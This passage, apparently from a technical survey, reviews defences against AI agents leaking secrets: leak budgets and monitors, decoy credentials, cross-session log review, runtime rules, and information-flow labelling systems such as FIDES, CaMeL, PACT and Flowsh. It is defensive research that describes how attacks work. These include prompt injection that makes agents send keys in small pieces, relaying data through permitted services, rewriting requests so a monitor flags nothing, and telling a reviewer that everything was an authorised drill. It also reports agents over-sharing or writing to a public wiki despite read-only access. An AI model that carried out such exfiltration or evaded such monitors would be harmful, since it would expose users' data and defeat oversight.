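Calculating this sum for a language model is much harder, since it depends on what the model would have written if the secret had been different. A designer can avoid the problem by assigning a fixed number of points to each kind of disclosure. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows a cloud model only abstract descriptions of a user's files. A local program keeps a total for each file, adding 0.5 points for revealing its type, 2 for its role and 3 for a relationship to another file.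 It refuses any request that would take the total past a limit. The total carries over from turn to turn, so spreading out the questions doesn't get around the limit. The points reflect a judgement about how identifying each detail is, and the paper doesn't present them as a formal guarantee about how much information can leak.

### How NIMBUS estimates a leak

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, June 2026) describes NIMBUS, a monitor that tries to estimate how much information an agent leaks. It scores each of the agent's replies, adds the score to a running total and blocks the reply if the total has reached a set limit.

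The score comes from something like a police line-up. A trained model called a critic receives the reply, the conversation so far, the real secret and 16 false ones. It rates how well each secret fits the reply. If the critic gives the real one a probability of *p*, the score in bits is

*Î* = log₂ 17 + log₂ *p*.

A critic with no information about the secret gives each of the 17 candidates the same probability, so the score is 0. If it gives the real secret a probability of one half, the score is about 3.09. If it gives the real secret a probability of 1, the score is log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09, the maximum for one turn.

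This ceiling makes NIMBUS unsuitable for large, sudden leaks. A reply containing an entire key scores at most 4.09 bits. With a budget of 10 bits, NIMBUS can't block anything before the third turn, because two turns score at most 8.17 bits. An attacker who obtains a key in two halves would already have all of it. Adding false secrets raises the ceiling slowly, and a 10-bit ceiling would require 1,023. Chauhan and Revankar rely on other monitors for large leaks, including one that examines the model's internal activity before it writes a reply.

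NIMBUS was tested on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a small part of a secret. With a budget of 10 bits, it detected 90% of the attacks, at turn 9 on average. Llama Guard, which judged each turn separately, detected 12%, and a search for the secret's exact text detected none.

Most of the attacks that NIMBUS missed happened early in conversations that ended before the score reached the budget. Early leaks may be common. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) studied groups of agents and found that 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, with little new disclosure later. An attacker who spaces out a theft would produce a different pattern, but a monitor that needs several turns to react will miss many quick leaks.

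NIMBUS blocked nothing by mistake in this test, but every conversation contained an attack, so the result is weak evidence about long honest conversations. The score accumulates, so if the critic gave harmless replies an average of 0.1 bits, NIMBUS would block an honest conversation at turn 100.

The budget also doesn't guarantee a limit on the actual leak, because the estimation method gives a lower bound and an agent may have revealed more information than the total. Starting a new session resets the total unless the software stores it.

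The most serious gap for agents is that the NIMBUS prototype doesn't cover credentials in tool arguments, which Chauhan and Revankar call "a severe structural blind spot". They recommend applying the same accounting to arguments before the agent sends them.

### A budget with a proven limit

A system that controls how private data affects its output can calculate an upper limit on the leak. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, do this in a narrow setting. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, while a larger cloud model helps write the answer without seeing the document. The device chooses every token and keeps a running total of how far the document shifts its choices from those based only on the cloud model's suggestions. When the total reaches a set limit, the document stops influencing the answer.

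The ledger measures information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, and a six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, the cloud provider has at most a 34% chance of guessing the code. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the user would have to set the budget at 0.006 nats, and the document could then barely affect the answer.

Budgets add up across answers. Four answers at 4 nats each total 16 nats, which is more than the code contains, so the guarantee no longer protects the code. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping one ledger per document. A fresh budget for each answer would have the same weakness as a lookup counter that resets with each session.

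Strict budgets can also make the system useless. On maths problems with private numbers, the small model answered 41% correctly alone and 83% with the cloud model's help and no budget. Those assisted answers used an average of 72 nats. With a 16-nat budget, accuracy dropped to 2% because the system fell back on a cloud model that had no access to the numbers. Short answers about documents needed a median of 10 nats, so a 16-nat budget made little difference to their quality. But that budget is too loose to guarantee the safety of a six-digit code.

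### Decoy credentials

Another way to detect theft is to plant decoys that only a thief would use, which security engineers call honeytokens. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), Spitzner's early categories of honeytokens included fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. A fake key has no legitimate use, so its appearance in an agent's output is strong evidence of a leak.

Suppose an agent's prompt contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and an attacker takes one at random. Chauhan and Revankar give the probability of detection as

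*k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − miss rate),

where the miss rate is the chance that the detector overlooks a decoy that leaks. With two real credentials and a miss rate of 1%, two decoys give a 49.5% chance of detection, eight give 79.2% and eighteen give 89.1%. If the software keeps real credentials out of the prompt altogether, *m* is 0 and a single decoy gives 99%.

An attacker who takes more than one credential is easier to catch. With two real credentials and eight decoys, someone who takes two at random has a 97.8% chance of taking at least one decoy. But the formula fails if the attacker can tell which credentials are real, for example from a label such as "production database" or a record of the agent using one key successfully.

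Decoys work less well against slow leaks if the detector searches the agent's output for the whole fake key. In the test with 50 conversations, planted decoys alone caught 6% of the attacks. Checking for the decoy at the service that accepts the key works better. The attacker has to put the pieces together to log in, so the service receives the complete decoy however many calls it took to steal.

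Decoy records can also catch someone copying a database. Suppose a company adds 50 fake customers to its 5,000 real ones, and an attacker opens 20 records per session to match normal use. The chance that the attacker has opened a fake one is about 18% after the first session and 87% after the tenth, or 200 lookups. Counting lookups per session would not reveal the copying, because each session has a normal number. These percentages assume the attacker picks records at random and can't recognise the fakes. The company must also exclude legitimate jobs that read every customer, such as a monthly report, or they will set off the alarm each time.

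### Reading many sessions together

Some leaks involve neither an unusual number of lookups nor a recognisable secret. A user might ask an agent what data sources it can reach, then ask it to read a configuration file, summarise the file and send the summary to an outside address, each in a separate session. A person who read all four requests together might see the plan. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether language models can do the same, using CSTM-Bench, a test released in April 2026.

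CSTM-Bench has two versions, or splits, with 54 scenarios each. In each split, 26 scenarios contain attacks, one for each of 26 types, 14 contain ordinary work, and 14 contain honest work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals. Azarafrooz compared three ways of reading them, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- A single-session judge reads each session separately and flags the scenario if any session breaks the agent's rules.
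- A full-log reader gets every user message from every session at once.
- A memory reader gets a selection of up to 50 items that a ranking program considers most likely to matter.

For the harder split, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the sessions that the single-session judge had flagged. It made the requests sound authorised but had to keep details such as file paths and web addresses. It had up to six attempts at each session and got 90 of 113 past the judge.

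| Reader | Attacks found, easier split | Attacks found, harder split | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 26 of 26 (100%) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 21% | 64% |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 0% | 50% |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 (96%) | 19 of 26 (73%) | 0% | 21% |

The single-session judge and the full-log reader each lost about half their recall, the share of attacks they found, on the harder split. The judge's drop is partly due to the test itself, because Opus kept rewriting the attacks until that judge flagged nothing. The full-log reader's drop is more informative, because Opus never received its verdicts.

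On the harder split, the full-log reader found 5 of the 12 attacks that the judge missed, but it missed 6 that the judge found, even though it was given the same suspicious sessions. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious requests get lost among many that look authorised. The longest log filled only 14.8% of the model's context window, so lack of space was not the problem. The memory reader probably did better because it had less harmless text to read.

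These results are a reason to test short memories further, but not to assume they always outperform full logs. On the harder split, the 95% confidence intervals for recall overlap, at about 54% to 86% for the memory reader and 32% to 68% for the full-log reader. Azarafrooz also warns that the samples are too small for precise comparisons. The data is synthetic, and the judge, the readers and the rewriter are all Claude models. Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI and separately tested a commercial version of the memory, so there may be a business interest in the result.

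CSTM-Bench is also an imperfect test of leaks through tool calls because its readers see users' messages, not the arguments that agents send. If an agent over-shares on its own or follows instructions in a planted document, those messages may contain no sign of the leak.

### False alarms from honest bulk work

Legitimate work often involves many calls. The accounts clerk's 400 invoices would exceed a limit of 200 calls per session, and the 500 transfers in *Agent Control Protocol* could equally have been a payroll run, so counting calls can't distinguish legitimate work from misuse. An administrator can raise the limit for a particular job, account and period, but whoever controls that account can then take more data during that period.

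Alarms can also far outnumber attacks even when a detector does fairly well. The memory reader wrongly flagged 3 of the 14 honest scenarios that resembled attacks. If a company had 1,000 of these honest scenarios for every 10 attacks, and the rates on the harder split held, its analysts would get about 214 false alarms and 7 real ones.

Rules about the order of events can help separate honest work from theft. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of allowing a refund only after the agent has checked the refund policy. Under another rule, once the agent has read untrusted text, it needs a new confirmation before sending anything. The paper's system caught all four violations in a small demonstration and raised no false alarm on a compliant example. The researchers built these minimal cases to show what a checker without memory would miss.

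Results on recorded agent runs are more mixed. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied five general rules to recordings from AgentDojo, a prompt injection test. Each rule required approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as a payment or deletion. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, a false alarm rate that would make them useless for automatic blocking.

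These problems come largely from gaps in the recordings. They contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every payment as unapproved, including the ones the user had asked for. They also lack the timestamps needed to apply rules about a period, such as "within 24 hours". An organisation that wants to use rules like these has to record approvals and times along with its tool calls.

### The costs of keeping logs

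How much an organisation has to record depends on the method. A lookup counter needs only the account, the record's identifier and the time. To avoid listing which customers each employee looked up, the software can replace the identifiers with keyed hashes, codes that nobody can easily reverse without the key. It can still compare the hashes to count how many different records an account has opened.

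Investigators need the tool-call arguments themselves to find a secret that an agent sent in fragments. A full log of these arguments may include customers' medical details, employees' private questions and any password that an agent sent by mistake. An intruder who gains access to the log can steal all of this at once.

Logs of MCP calls may also contain handles, which work like keys on servers without login. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs and advises limiting how long each one lasts on such servers. The logging software should also remove any handles it recognises.

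Using a language model to review the log creates further risks. If the model runs in another company's cloud, the organisation sends that company the very data it wants to protect. An attacker can also write messages to mislead the reviewing model. CSTM-Bench includes attacks in which harmless-looking requests from several sessions combine into an instruction to ignore the evidence, and others in which the attacker claims in a final message that everything before it was an authorised drill.

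Deleting old tool-call arguments from the log limits the damage if someone steals it, but erases evidence of slow leaks. One compromise is to delete the arguments and keep the daily totals for each account and database. The totals could still show that an account had opened 200 extra records every month for a year, though not what happened to them.

### When the alarm comes too late

An analyst who searches yesterday's log can find a leak only after the data has left. The full-log reader in CSTM-Bench has the same problem because it gives its verdict after receiving all the messages. Azarafrooz argues that detection should happen as requests arrive.

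Even a prompt alarm may not leave enough time to prevent most of a leak. Suppose an agent is working through 5,000 records at one per second, and a counter alerts an analyst at 200. If the analyst takes an hour to respond, the agent will have opened another 3,600 records, for a total of 3,800. If the counter blocks the next lookup instead, the loss stays at 200. Automatic checks can be fast enough for this, since the checker in *Agent Control Protocol* typically took less than a millionth of a second per decision. It is harder to decide whether a program should be allowed to interrupt work that may be legitimate.

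Rules based on history don't always fire in time either. In the AgentDojo recordings, Kekatos and colleagues found that a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, only at that call in 17.7% and never in 29.9%. Early warnings typically came just one call ahead. A program could block the final call, but a person reading alerts would have almost no chance to step in.

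A late alarm is most useful for secrets that the organisation can change, such as keys. The organisation can replace a stolen key within minutes, and if the attacker hasn't used it yet, the theft may do no harm. If customer records are stolen, the organisation can stop further copying and tell the people affected, but it can't make the stolen copies useless.

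## Labelling data and restricting where it may go

Information-flow control attaches the relevant history to the data, whereas a monitor that stores earlier calls has to work out from them whether a leak is under way. Software labels each piece of data at its source, carries the label through every step and checks it wherever data can leave. Dorothy Denning set out the underlying mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to agents.

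### How labels combine

A confidentiality label can simply list who may read the data. When a program combines two values, only people on both lists may read the result. If *A*, *B* and *C* may read one file and *B*, *C* and *D* may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

{*A*, *B*, *C*} ∩ {*B*, *C*, *D*} = {*B*, *C*}.

An integrity label records whether data came from a trusted source. Anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted too.

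Costa and colleagues describe two rules that software can apply before a tool call. The confidentiality rule requires every recipient to be on the data's list of readers, which limits what a misled agent can give away. The integrity rule allows an agent to take a consequential action only if the decision rests entirely on trusted data, so a planted instruction can't trigger the call.

### One key in four pieces

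Suppose a program reads an access key that only the operations team may see, cuts it into four pieces and tries to send each piece to an outside server. Each piece keeps the key's label, whatever else the program does to it.

| Piece | What the program does with it | Who may read the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends it unchanged | Operations team | Refused |
| 2 | Converts it to numbers | Operations team | Refused |
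| 3 | Puts it in a public sentence | Everyone ∩ operations team = operations team | Refused |
| 4 | Saves it and sends it the next day | Operations team, if the file keeps the label | Refused |

The check compares the destination with the label and ignores the text, so it still works when a four-character piece is too short for a filter to recognise. It also needs no record of the other three calls, because the label carries the history that a per-call check normally lacks.

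### Why labels spread through a language model

The software can follow the key through a program because it has access to each operation, but it can't do this inside a language model. If the key enters the prompt, the model can write out the four pieces itself, and nothing marks which words of its output came from the key.

The cautious solution is to give the key's label to everything the model writes afterwards. This still stops all four pieces, but it also stops a later weather lookup for "Austin". *GIF* (2026) calls this problem "overtaint" and explains that any token may weakly affect any later one. It proposes measuring how much information flows through the model instead of treating every possible influence alike.

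Another approach is to hide the restricted value from the model. *APPA* (2026) does this by letting an agent read confidential data in a separate branch of the conversation. The branch inherits the existing restrictions, and checking what it returns keeps the main conversation from losing access to its tools.

### FIDES hides values behind names

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, replaces restricted values with variable names. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

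1. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns the emails with labels marking their text as untrusted.
2. FIDES stores the text in a variable and puts only its name, such as `#read_emails_0`, in the prompt.
3. The main model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary under another name and gives it the emails' label.
4. The main model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's address and the name of the summary.
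5. FIDES checks the labels and, if they satisfy the policy, replaces the name with the text and sends the message.

A planted instruction in an email could distort the summary, but it can't make the main model choose a different recipient or add another call, because that model never reads the summary.

Sometimes the main model needs a fact about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. It can get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model and receive only that answer. A single bit can hardly carry a planted instruction, though many such answers could add up to a leak. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that an auditor can't easily tell a harmless use of this exception from a leak.

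Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in May 2025 on AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks, after the researchers corrected a few cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four categories, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for a basic agent with the same checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

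The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

FIDES also doesn't track what an agent reveals by its choice of calls, as when Claude spelled out a user's name by following links. Costa and colleagues consider a stricter rule impractical because it would essentially ban an agent from taking publicly visible actions after reading anything secret.

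### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of finding Bob's email address in a channel's messages and sending him a meeting reminder:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to get the messages, extract the address and send the reminder.
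2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model without tools extracts the address from the messages.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call.

Text planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. A policy can stop this by refusing any recipient taken from untrusted messages. But it would also refuse Bob's real address if the agent found it in one of those messages.

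Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its policy checks turned on. They also found gaps in its tracking. For example, when a secret affects which steps the program skips, CaMeL may not label the result. To avoid such gaps, they built an agent on a small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its label tracking is sound. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks.

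Planning in advance works badly when a task depends on instructions the agent hasn't read yet. Zhang and Lu (2026) report in *ATrust* that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 shopping, daily-life and GitHub tasks that contains many such instructions. Their system, ATrust, uses a small trained model to admit only the outside information that the task needs. With GPT-4o, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 4.4% and improved task completion. But the small model can misjudge a passage, so ATrust can't offer the firm guarantee that a fixed rule can.

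### PACT tracks each argument

Some outside data belongs in one argument of a call but not in another. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss, the page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which gives each argument a role, such as "target", "command", "credential" or "content", and sets a minimum level of trust for each role.

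PACT also keeps a provenance label for each value. A value made by combining two others keeps all their sources and the lower of their trust levels. Before a call, PACT compares each argument's trust level with the minimum for its role. Fu and Fu use provenance in ArguShield to decide whether to release a private value, while PACT uses it mainly to stop outside text from controlling an action.

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo in May 2026 with five models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen-max. The test had 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks.

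| Defence | Tasks completed, by model | Attacks stopped, by model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6–60.8% | 24–26 of 27 |
| FIDES | 19.6–59.8% | 23–26 of 27 |
| CaMeL | 11.3–30.9% | 27 of 27 |
| PACT | 18.6–46.4% | 27 of 27 |

PACT's most convincing result is that it completed more tasks than CaMeL with every model. The security scores are less informative because the unprotected agents already resisted at least 24 of the attacks. The paper is also inconsistent about two of the models, for which its text says PACT stopped 26 of 27 attacks (96.3%). FIDES scored worse than in its creators' test, which used different models and policies.

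Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, and CaMeL's policies can inspect individual arguments. Fan and colleagues therefore overstate how much PACT differs from these systems when they criticise them for judging a tool call as a whole. PACT's more useful contribution may be assigning the roles automatically.

On 20 real MCP tools, PACT automatically assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4% of the time. It infers provenance partly by matching an argument's text to earlier values, so it might not recognise a four-character piece of a key that a model had written out. *PACE* (2026), a later system, also matches arguments to recorded values, because labels get lost when data passes through steps the software can't follow.

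FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, keeps track of which sensitive records the agent has read and gives those records to a checker along with the outgoing text. The checker can then look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies.

### Labels that stay with files

Coding agents pose a further problem because a single shell command can read many files and contact several websites. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026), by a team that includes creators of FIDES, tracks what a command actually does. It runs the command in a sandbox, records the files the command opens and combines their labels. A proxy checks each network request before it leaves.

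Flowsh stores the labels with the files, so they carry over to later sessions. If an agent copies restricted data into `report.csv`, the label still shows where the data came from, despite the harmless file name. *SPA* (2026) also applies information-flow control to agents that persist across requests.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office tasks with GPT-6.2 Sol, running each task three times. For the attacks, they assumed the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading the planted text. This is a harder test than AgentDojo because the model's own resistance doesn't help.

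| Setting | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Approval requests per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | None |
| Ordinary sandbox with a network allowlist | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | None |
| Flowsh without approvals | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | None |
| Flowsh with a perfect approver | 88.2% | 0 of 45 | 1.2 |

Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 24 runs of tasks that didn't mix untrusted text with confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both. The lethal trifecta arises in those mixed tasks, so Flowsh is least useful for the work that most needs protection. Asking for approval recovers much of the loss, but the test used a perfect approver that refused every attack and allowed everything else, which real users don't do.

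### Destination allowlists and relays

An allowlist of destinations is much simpler than labelling because an administrator only has to list the permitted addresses. It stopped every attempted leak in the *Silent Egress* tests, but a permitted service can still relay data to someone who isn't permitted to receive it.

A company may allow `github.com` because its coding agents need it. But anyone can open an account there, so an agent could post a customer file to a stranger's public project without contacting an unapproved address. Services for shared documents, online forms and email create the same problem. Acharya and Gupta also describe attacks that use a logging or analytics tool to send the data out.

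An agent that is only allowed to read websites can still leak data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents. Flowsh therefore treats every web request as a way of sending data.

Flowsh still gives each site a single label, so it can't distinguish the company's private GitHub project from a stranger's public one. Kim and colleagues suggest also considering the request's credentials. A company could issue credentials that work only for its own projects, but its proxy would also have to refuse unfamiliar ones, because a planted instruction could supply the attacker's login. The three successful attacks on the ordinary sandbox changed a protected file and didn't use a relay, so the test provides little evidence of how often relays succeed.

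### Tools with fixed recipients

Developers can further restrict where data goes by designing tools that can't send it to arbitrary recipients. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists free-form fields for recipients, channels and web addresses among common developer mistakes. A tool that posts project updates could offer a choice of three boards, or always post to the same one and have no address argument. The server has to enforce this restriction, because the paper also counts relying on the agent to restrict itself as a mistake.

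Limiting a tool to one recipient doesn't prevent it from sending that recipient the wrong data. In the invoice task, the outside auditor was allowed to receive the totals but not the raw rows, and a tool that could email only the auditor would still have sent both. Labels restricting the rows to the firm would have blocked the rows. But the totals come from those rows and inherit their label, so a strict check would block the totals too.

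Someone therefore has to authorise relaxing the label, a step security engineers call declassification. In this task, a short program could add up the invoices and release only the totals. That would be safer than releasing a summary written by a model, which might include a bank account number.

### Separating the reader from the sender

Another structural measure is to divide the work between an agent that reads outside text but can't send anything and a second agent that can send but never sees that text directly. The division fails if the second agent receives the first agent's output as an instruction.

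*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user wanted a summary sent to Julie on Slack, but the database also contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent both the Slack message and the email.

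The remedy was to pass trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the messaging agent's planning model received only the instructions. In an October 2026 test with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% when separate channels were added. The demonstration shows that the small gap between the last two figures is real. Separate channels also reduced task completion, though less for stronger models.

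### Coverage of the three leak patterns

| Measure | Sensitive arguments | Unapproved tool server | Many small calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels listing permitted readers | Stop restricted values from reaching the wrong recipient | Stop restricted values but not public ones | Stop pieces of a secret but not permitted facts that add up |
| Destination allowlist | Doesn't limit what an approved recipient gets | Stops connections to unlisted remote servers | Stops every piece sent to an unlisted address |
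| Tools with fixed recipients | Don't limit what that recipient gets | Don't help, because the server's operator designs the tools | Stop pieces from going to other recipients |
| Separate reader and sender | Stops planted instructions but not over-disclosure | Doesn't stop the connection | Stops planted instructions but not permitted calls |

Labels have the widest coverage, but they don't track how many calls an agent makes. Label checks would allow all 400 of the accounts clerk's calls to an approved currency converter, as well as a support agent's lookups of every customer. These cases still need a counter or a budget.

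Labels also work only if someone sets them correctly at the source. FIDES normally treats the user's messages as public, so it wouldn't stop an agent from putting the name of the user's cancer hospital in a weather lookup. In the Flowsh tests, the policy let confidential data go to any site as long as the agent had read only trusted text, because it assumed the user intended such transfers. That assumption fails when an agent shares too much even though no one has attacked it. Kim and colleagues note that a stricter policy could cover such mistakes but might require more approvals.

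Existing records may not include a list of who should be allowed to read them. Costa and colleagues inferred this list for emails from the sender and recipients, but people often share emails more widely. Listing too few readers blocks legitimate work, while listing too many lets data leak.

Finally, the data has to pass through a point where its labels can be checked. An unapproved local server may be able to send out the user's files without a tool call, so neither FIDES nor CaMeL can check the files' labels. The organisation would have to confine the server itself, much as Flowsh confines shell commands, and route the server's network traffic through a proxy. If an employee starts the server outside that confinement, labels protect only the data that the agent sends to it.
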